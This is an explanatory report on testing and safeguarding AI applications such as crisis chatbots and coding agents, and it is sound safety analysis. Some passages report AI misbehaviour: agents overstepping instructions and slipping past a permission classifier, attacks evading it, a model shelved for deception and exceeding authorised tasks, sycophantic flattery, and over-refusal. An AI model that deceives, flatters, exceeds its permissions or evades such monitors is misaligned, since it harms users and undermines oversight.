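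A measure can also cover only half of a requirement. When OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5, it used a score called "not_unsafe", which checks that a reply contains nothing the company's policy forbids. That score suits the ban on describing methods, but a blank reply would pass, and one model in the DistressBench tests returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The developer of the crisis chatbot therefore has to count a blank reply as a failure.

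Someone must then judge each reply, and experts sometimes disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of the model's replies. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement was 0.77 after correcting for chance, which is stronger than 77% raw agreement because raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance. The specific questions may have helped, although the two groups judged different material. A language model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the tests, so an outside group might agree less.

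Errors in judging matter more as the limit gets stricter. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, a perfect chatbot would get about six false failures in 299 tests and would almost never finish without one. A person should therefore review every apparent failure. They should also review a sample of the passes, because a judge that misses real failures makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

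The developer also needs two test sets. One should resemble real use, so that its failure rate estimates how often the system fails the public. The other should be as hard as possible, to find faults and compare versions. On OpenAI's hard set of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, an update raised compliance with the company's rules from 77% to 91%. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to cause failures, and it warns that the error rates, including the remaining 9%, do not represent ordinary traffic.

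### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the chatbot has a failure rate of *p*, and each test is an independent, random example of the conversations that the requirement covers. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough tests that a chatbot failing at that rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

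(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The first logarithm is about −3, and for small *p* the second is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a limit of 1%, the exact answer is 299 tests without a failure.

A developer can allow one failure in exchange for more tests. The chance of exactly one failure is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so the condition becomes:

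(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

For 1%, this gives 473 tests.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests if no failure is allowed | Tests if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

A chatbot's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Allowing one failure in 473 tests raises that 74% to 92%, so a good chatbot is more likely to pass the longer test, while the public gets the same protection.

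The developer must choose the number of tests and allowed failures in advance. A chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs five fresh sets of tests and reports only the best, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

The tests must also be independent. Repeating one conversation 299 times shows almost nothing about how the chatbot handles other conversations. Slight rewordings of the same message have this problem to a lesser degree, because a chatbot that fails one is somewhat more likely to fail the rest.

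Even a large number of independent tests is misleading if they do not resemble real use. Suppose half the people who state an intention to die use plain words and half use slang or make spelling mistakes. The chatbot fails 0.1% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its true failure rate is about 5%. If the testers write only plain sentences, the chatbot has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests, and the developer would announce a failure rate below 1%. Testing 30,000 more plain sentences would make the developer more confident in that wrong figure, because the calculation covers only the kind of conversation tested.

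The DistressBench conversations have limits of this kind. They are in English, assume American crisis services, and contain at most five user messages, which the researchers fixed in advance. A real user may write for hours and react to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that its tests of whether the model behaves as intended do not establish reliability across settings, even when they find no failures.

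As with facial recognition, one average is not enough, so the developer may want a separate limit for each combination of language, age group (adults or minors), and stage of the conversation (early or late messages). With two languages, there are eight combinations, which require 2,392 tests instead of 299.

### Why one successful try is not reliability

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply once and a bad one the next time. Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it succeeds on every try.

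The Google researchers collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ slightly in wording or appearance. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate each model's chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which is 16 correct answers out of 16.

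The five most consistent models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires every answer to be right. Small differences between models also grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are random, it has an 85% chance (0.99^16) of getting 16 answers in a row right. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so with random errors it would have scored about 70% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 right answers in a row. It scored 92.4% because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions they never got right and half from questions they sometimes got right.

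A crisis chatbot could fail in both ways. If it never recognises a certain slang expression, people who use that expression won't get help however often they try, and the developer needs to test many different wordings to find the problem. If it fails on a wording one time in five, a single test of that wording has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and four tests have a 41% chance of all missing it. The developer should therefore repeat each conversation several times and vary its wording, but count related conversations as one group when calculating the sample size.

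The 86% figure does not measure crisis replies. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Everyday reliability on easy questions is probably higher. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it had less computation for reasoning, so a developer who later reduces a model's reasoning to save money has to test it again.

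### Recording the link from hazard to test

The last step is to write down which test covers which hazard. Engineers call this traceability. For the chatbot, one record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Text chat in the US, in English and Spanish, ages 13 and over, up to 300 messages; model version and settings |
| Hazard | A user states an intention to die and gets no usable route to help |
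| Requirement | The testable version above |
| Measure | Share of replies that break any part of the rule; clinicians review every apparent failure and a sample of passes |
| Test set | 473 independent conversations for each of eight groups, resembling real use |
| Acceptance threshold | Failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, so at most one failure per group |
| Responsible person | A named safety manager, who approves the result and any later change |

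The record is most useful after something goes wrong. If a user in crisis writes in Polish and gets no help, the team can see that the context of use left out Polish, so more tests in English would not have helped. If the user wrote in English but was 400 messages in, the limit on conversation length was wrong. The team can also use the record to find which tests to repeat when the developer changes the model and which hazards have no test.

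### When requirements conflict

A chatbot that treats every sad message as an emergency would miss few crises but fail many other users, like a medical chatbot that sends everyone to hospital. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. The requirement therefore needs separate limits for missed crises and needless interruptions.

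Rarity makes this conflict sharper. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a developer can choose between two settings for software that detects such messages. The detection rates here are invented:

| Setting | Crisis messages found | Crisis messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: finds 95%, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 475 | 25 | About 10,000 |
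| Cautious: finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 400 | 100 | About 1,000 |

The sensitive setting finds 75 more crisis messages but raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or 120 for each extra message found. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after an alarm. If the chatbot asks a kind question, reaching one more person in danger justifies 120 unnecessary questions. If it ends the conversation or calls the police, the sensitive setting could do serious harm. Bentley and colleagues rate the potential for harm as low for false alarms and high for missed signs. This is reasonable for a chatbot that can only reply, but less so for one that can alert the authorities.

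Changing the setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better system can reduce both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than an earlier model and also refused fewer harmless ones. The company has also worked on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. In its internal tests, everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without summaries of earlier safety signals, and users had no meaningful preference either way. Developers should report both error rates together, because an improvement in only one may only reflect a change of setting.

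Privacy conflicts with the crisis requirement in another way. Saltz and Leibowicz write that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of future risk, but most AI systems have no access to this history. A chatbot that stored earlier conversations might detect danger sooner, but an intruder could steal this record of the user's mental health, and some users would say less if they knew it existed.

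Testing can also conflict with privacy. The best way to make a test set resemble real use is to read real conversations, but people in crisis have good reason to expect that strangers won't read theirs. Rein and colleagues avoided this problem by using only invented conversations, which makes it harder to know how well their results apply to actual users. Participants in the workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz describe suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive data and give researchers access, so that the data would not stay inside any one AI company. The developer can also make privacy testable, for example by requiring that staff see only flagged conversations with names removed and that the company delete these after 30 days.

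### Who may set the threshold?

Statistics can show whether a chatbot meets a 1% limit on failures, but not whether that limit is acceptable. If each of the 1.2 million people who showed ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week had one such exchange, a 1% failure rate would leave 12,000 without a proper reply. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave 120. Checking the stricter limit takes about 30,000 tests, which a clinician would need 1,500 hours to review at three minutes each. A large AI company could afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

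Developers know best what their systems can do, and at present they mostly choose their own limits. But a lenient limit saves them money and lets them release products sooner, while the user bears the harm. Participants in a workshop at OpenAI's offices, including staff from leading AI companies, broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria. Bentley and colleagues note that there are still no universal guidelines for what a chatbot must do when a user is at risk of suicide.

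Clinicians can judge whether a reply is safe, but they have no special authority to decide how many unsafe replies society should tolerate. People who have been through a crisis can explain which false alarms would have driven them away, which an engineer might not guess. For failures that can cost lives, a public authority is best placed to set the upper limit after hearing from both groups, because it answers to people who have no contract with the developer and no say in the developer's decisions. Developers could still set stricter limits.

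An authority would have to choose the limit on failures and the definition of failure together. Even the strongest model in the DistressBench tests missed a resource action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised. A limit of 1% on that measure would rule out every model tested, and companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse to talk to distressed people. The same limit would be much easier to meet if failure meant offering no route to human help. Until an authority sets a limit, a developer can publish its own limit and definition before testing starts. If it waited until afterwards, it could choose a limit that its chatbot had already met.

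## What do developers build and monitor to meet the requirements?

Once someone has set a limit on failures, the developer has to build a chatbot that stays below it. A single safeguard is unlikely to be enough, so developers use several in a row. If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous replies independently, only 1 in 1,000 would get through all three. But safeguards tend to miss the same hard cases, so more dangerous replies get through than this calculation suggests.

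Suppose a user tells the crisis-response chatbot that she intends to end her life. One filter checks her message, the model generates a reply, and another filter checks the reply before she sees it. Which rules apply depends on an earlier estimate of her age. If the filters detect a serious risk, the application may show a helpline or alert a person.

### Training and filters

A model's replies depend mostly on how its developer trained it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps that follow the basic training on text. The model first learns from examples of ideal replies written by people or other models. It then writes its own replies, and the developer scores them with a set of reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

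A trained model can respond well to a cry for help even if nobody listed its wording in advance. But training only makes good replies more likely, and its effect can weaken in long conversations. Changing the model's behaviour also takes a lot of work, because correcting one behaviour can disturb another, and the developer then has to repeat the tests.

A filter is usually a separate model, called a classifier, that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm. If the score is above a chosen cut-off, the application blocks the text, adds a helpline or raises an alert. A filter on replies can stop harmful instructions that the main model has already written. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content it should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. Filters also add delay and computing costs, but for rare dangers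 their biggest drawback is false alarms.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations that contain "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." Suppose a filter flags 95% of these people (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| Per million weekly users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
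|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| No explicit indicators | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alerts are right, or about one in eight. In general, the share of alerts that are right is:

*R* = *s* × *q* ÷ [*s* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)]

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity, and *q* is the share of users with explicit indicators. Perfect sensitivity would raise *R* only from 12.5% to 13.1%. Increasing specificity to 99.9% would raise *R* to 59%, because nearly all the errors come from the very large group of users without explicit indicators.

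The same problem affects the 0.15% figure. Counting the imaginary filter's alerts would put the share of users at risk at 1.14%, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

Seven of every eight people the filter flags are flagged by mistake, so the application should respond to an alert in a way that is acceptable for them. It can ask a gentle question or give a helpline number, but it should not call the police.

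A stronger response needs a further check. Suppose trained reviewers read the flagged conversations and confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. They would confirm about 1,280 real cases and 500 false ones, so 72% of their decisions to act would be right. But the number of people missed would rise from 75 to almost 220, because the reviewers would dismiss some real cases.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the hypothetical filter would produce over 11 million alerts a week. If each alert took five minutes to read, the work would require about 24,000 full-time reviewers.

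### Referring a user to a person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name someone to notify in a crisis, if that person accepts the role. If the software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of human reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the user's words.

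The worst likely result of a false alarm is an unnecessary call from a friend. The feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name or who never switch it on, and it requires strangers to read very private conversations. An hour can also be too long in an emergency, so the chatbot still has to offer a crisis service immediately.

The people who enrol may be at higher risk than the average user, which would make the alerts more accurate. If 1.5% of them had explicit indicators, ten times the share among users in general, 59% of the same hypothetical filter's alerts would be correct.

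OpenAI can alert parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. When it introduced these alerts, it acknowledged that some would be false but said it preferred to alert parents anyway, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), outside testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

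The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Waiting for more evidence is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it fails a teenager whose first conversation is dangerous. The Institute had separately pointed out that it is unknown how often alerts fail in ordinary use or how long they take to reach parents.

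### Has ChatGPT become safer in a crisis?

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It compared the new version with older ones in three ways:

| Subject | Estimated fall in unwanted replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in unwanted replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliance on hard automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
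|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% and 97% |

All nine comparisons favour the new version, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one test. Its size is less certain. On the psychosis tests, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the estimated drop in real use was 65%. OpenAI wrote the definition of a good reply, trained the model towards it and then scored the model against it. It also did not publish the failure rates in real use, so a fall of 65% could mean from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. None of the comparisons measured what happened to the users.

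Newer work deals with danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in the company's internal tests. When warning signs were spread over separate conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. ChatGPT now keeps summaries of earlier danger signs for a limited time. These scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about a person's state of mind.

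Independent evidence supports part of this account. In 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Models still had trouble with less obvious signs of crisis, especially when they treated the user's situation as a practical task.

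Transluce also compared public chatbots with the same models accessed directly, as developers can, without the app. The public versions showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. This suggests that most of the protection in these conversations comes from training, and that the layers around the model add less than one might expect.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's results are less favourable. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, using the same ones before and after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make over a quarter of the crisis referrals that the Institute considered necessary, and some protections had got worse. The Institute takes money from philanthropists and the industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full control of its results. Its findings and OpenAI's can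 both be right, because a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still fall short of the Institute's standard.

### Estimating a user's age

Stricter rules for teenagers protect only the users an application identifies as teenagers. A stated birth date is easy to collect but often false. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that also uses the age of the account, when the person is usually active and how they use the service. If the model estimates that someone may be under 18, or if its estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT reduces their exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm.

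The system can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would lack the extra protections. The figure became public because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic text for adults, a plan it postponed indefinitely in March 2026. Classing a minor as an adult can do more harm when adult accounts permit more.

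The Youth AI Safety Institute found that its test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version, even after testers gave their age as 13. The system can therefore fail to act when users state their age. The tests don't establish an error rate, because test accounts may lack the habits that would reveal a real teenager.

The system can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports on adults stuck in the teenage version. They can correct the mistake through an outside company, which may ask for an identity document or a selfie video. If the system misjudged 2% of 900 million adults, 18 million people would have to choose between a restricted service and handing over more personal data. A lower cut-off would protect more teenagers but put more adults in this position.

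### Checking facts against sources

The appliance shop's chatbot needs another safeguard because its most dangerous replies are ordinary factual mistakes. It answers from passages in the manuals, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A better version checks whether the passages are sufficient, searches again if they aren't, and declines to answer if it still finds nothing suitable.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for questions about skin disease, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but raised GPT-5's by only 0.3 percentage points. The gains were larger on open questions from case reports published after the models' training, with accuracy rising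 from 37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3 and from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5.

These figures cover only the questions, fewer than half of the total, for which the system found enough evidence within three rounds of searching. A shop that let the system answer only when it found enough evidence would send many customers to its staff, at least until it improved its library.

A supporting citation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Answers were right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who checked them agreed that at least one cited source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Requiring such support would therefore remove many errors, but about 1 in 14 of the supported answers would still be wrong. In the shop, a passage from the manual for last year's heater could support a false answer about this year's model.

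### Limiting what an agent can do

The simplest limit on an agent is a fixed one enforced by separate software, such as the shop's £50 cap on refunds. The cap applies whatever the model outputs, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken £40 refund, and an honest customer with a £60 claim has to wait for a member of staff.

Fixed limits are harder to write for an agent whose work varies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's approach for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run automatically. So do edits inside the project, because the programmer can review and reverse them. A classifier checks the remaining actions, including most commands and anything that affects other systems. It receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't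 lead it to a bad decision.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders what the quick check blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
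| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the needless interruptions but more than doubles the misses. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to permanent deletion.

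When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A false alarm disrupts the work less than it would if every block ended the task, so the developer can choose a stricter setting.

Another filter checks the files and web pages the agent reads for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 simulated attacks by Trajectory Labs succeeded against three Claude models with these protections on. The attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks.

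### When does human approval help?

The usual alternative is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants, who worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the participants, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

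Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers get more from an agent that interrupts them less. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and a programmer whose company's database is at stake would probably be more careful. But in this study, adding human review to the classifier would have helped little. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

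Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, and it affects experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

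| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy. The effect can be smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above a threshold in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting errors seemed larger.

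People can still be misled by faulty AI advice after being trained in AI or shown explanations of the advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received advice without them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

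In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 doctors answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the system wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These groups are small, and the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, doctors can easily mistake a source that seems to support a wrong answer for proof of it.

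The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake when correcting it took extra effort. An application that lets reviewers approve an output with one click but requires a six-question form to reject it is therefore likely to let more errors through.

It also helps to ask users for approval less often, and about something they can judge. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests for permission. Users probably rejected some harmless plans because they wanted something else, but they evidently read them.

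Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI system. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors saw their patients in person, so they had plenty of evidence of their own, whereas someone reading a written case has only the information in the text.

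For the crisis chatbot, this means reviewers should read the conversation and record a judgement before they see the filter's score. The developer should also occasionally slip in cases with a known answer, including some that the filter got wrong, to measure how many the reviewers miss.

### Releasing a system in stages

Human review is especially useful at the start, when the developer knows least about how a system behaves in use. A pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

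| Patients | Review by a doctor | What a doctor can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | The error itself |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards | Further harm to the patient and repeats of the error |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Repeats of errors that appear in the sample |

If the doctors find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 without one, it is below about 0.6%. These limits assume that doctors notice every error, which is doubtful after a long run of correct prescriptions. The weekly sample gives weaker protection. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error each week. The short list of treatments therefore matters at least as much as the review, because it limits the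 harm an unnoticed error can do.

A staged release does not help if the system should not be released at all. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The second fault is particularly serious in an agent, because permission limits have to hold even when the model repeatedly attempts actions outside them.

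OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The decision shows that a failed test can stop a commercially important product, but not whether the standard OpenAI set for itself was strict enough.

### Finding and reversing a bad release

OpenAI made the opposite decision in April 2025, when it released the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o. The model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reaction. Users' reactions are a poor way to detect sycophancy because users tend to like it.

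The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had a working older version. A developer can't do the same if it has deleted the old model or let other software come to depend on the new one.

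OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if testers' impressions were the only evidence. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is consistent with that promise.

Most faults are harder to notice than sudden flattery in every conversation. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 crisis exchanges a week and normally find five failed replies. Chance alone would produce 12 or more failures in only about one week out of 180, so 12 is a sensible alarm level. If an update doubled the true failure rate, the alarm would have only a 30% chance of going off in any given week and a 76% chance of going off within four weeks.

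If clinicians read only the conversations that the filter selects, they will never see the people it missed. In the earlier example, those 75 people are among the 988,590 whom the filter did not flag, or about 1 in 13,000. Finding even one of them by reading random conversations would invade the privacy of thousands of people and yield very little information. Developers therefore need other sources, such as complaints from users and families, reports from doctors, and simulated conversations in which the right answer is known. A user in crisis is unlikely to fill in a feedback form, so relatives and clinicians need a way to report a problem without an account.

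Developers should turn each confirmed failure into a test. If a customer reported the wrong answer about the heater, the software company would reproduce it, find that the search had fetched the wrong manual, and write perhaps 20 similar questions about other products. Engineers could use ten of them to develop the fix and save the other ten to check whether it works on products they had not studied.

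Anthropic used this method with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models. Apollo shared simulated attacks that had got past the classifier for Claude Code, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the repair worked beyond the examples that had prompted it. It also missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught, which is why developers should rerun all the old tests after every repair.

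## What evidence shows that an AI application meets its requirements?

Apollo's retest of the repaired classifier is good evidence because Anthropic had never seen the new attacks and could not prepare for them. Most buyers and members of the public get weaker evidence, such as a policy document or a certificate. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from least to most direct.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
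|---|---|---|
| The company's own documents | What the company promises and claims to have found | Whether the claims are true |
| A certificate for the management process | The company has a working procedure for managing AI risks | Whether any particular product is safe |
| Product tests | How often one version fails on one kind of input | Other inputs, later versions and effects on people |
| A safety case | Why the evidence supports a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Hazards that nobody thought of |
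| Independent assessment | Whether people outside the company reach the same conclusion | Whatever the company did not show them |
| Outcomes in the field | How much harm occurred in real use, compared with an alternative | Very rare events and new conditions |

Field outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they are available only after people have been exposed to the risk. Before release, a developer has to rely on the other kinds of evidence.

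### A company's own documents

Publishing a document is useful mainly because it commits the company to a claim that others can check. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

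METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A company can therefore be right about its product without giving enough evidence in its report, and a reader who has only that report can't tell whether the company is right.

Vague wording prevents even this kind of check. If a company writes in its safety framework that it "may consider" pausing development after a bad test, it can't violate that commitment, whether it pauses or not.

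### Why a certified process does not certify a product

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to control them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, then uses interviews and samples of records to check that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

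The standard does not set a failure rate for any product. Suppose the software company behind the appliance shop's chatbot accepts 1 dangerous answer in 100, records its reasons, tests every month and discusses the results with its managers. A competitor does the same with a limit of 1 in 10,000. Both companies could earn the same certificate, because both have a working process.

Sampling further limits what the certificate can show. If the company runs 200 AI projects and the auditor looks closely at 10 chosen at random, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing a single badly run project. The certificate still has some value to the shop, since a company with a procedure for updating documents is less likely to leave an old manual in the search function. But the shop would learn more about its own risk from a test on its own products.

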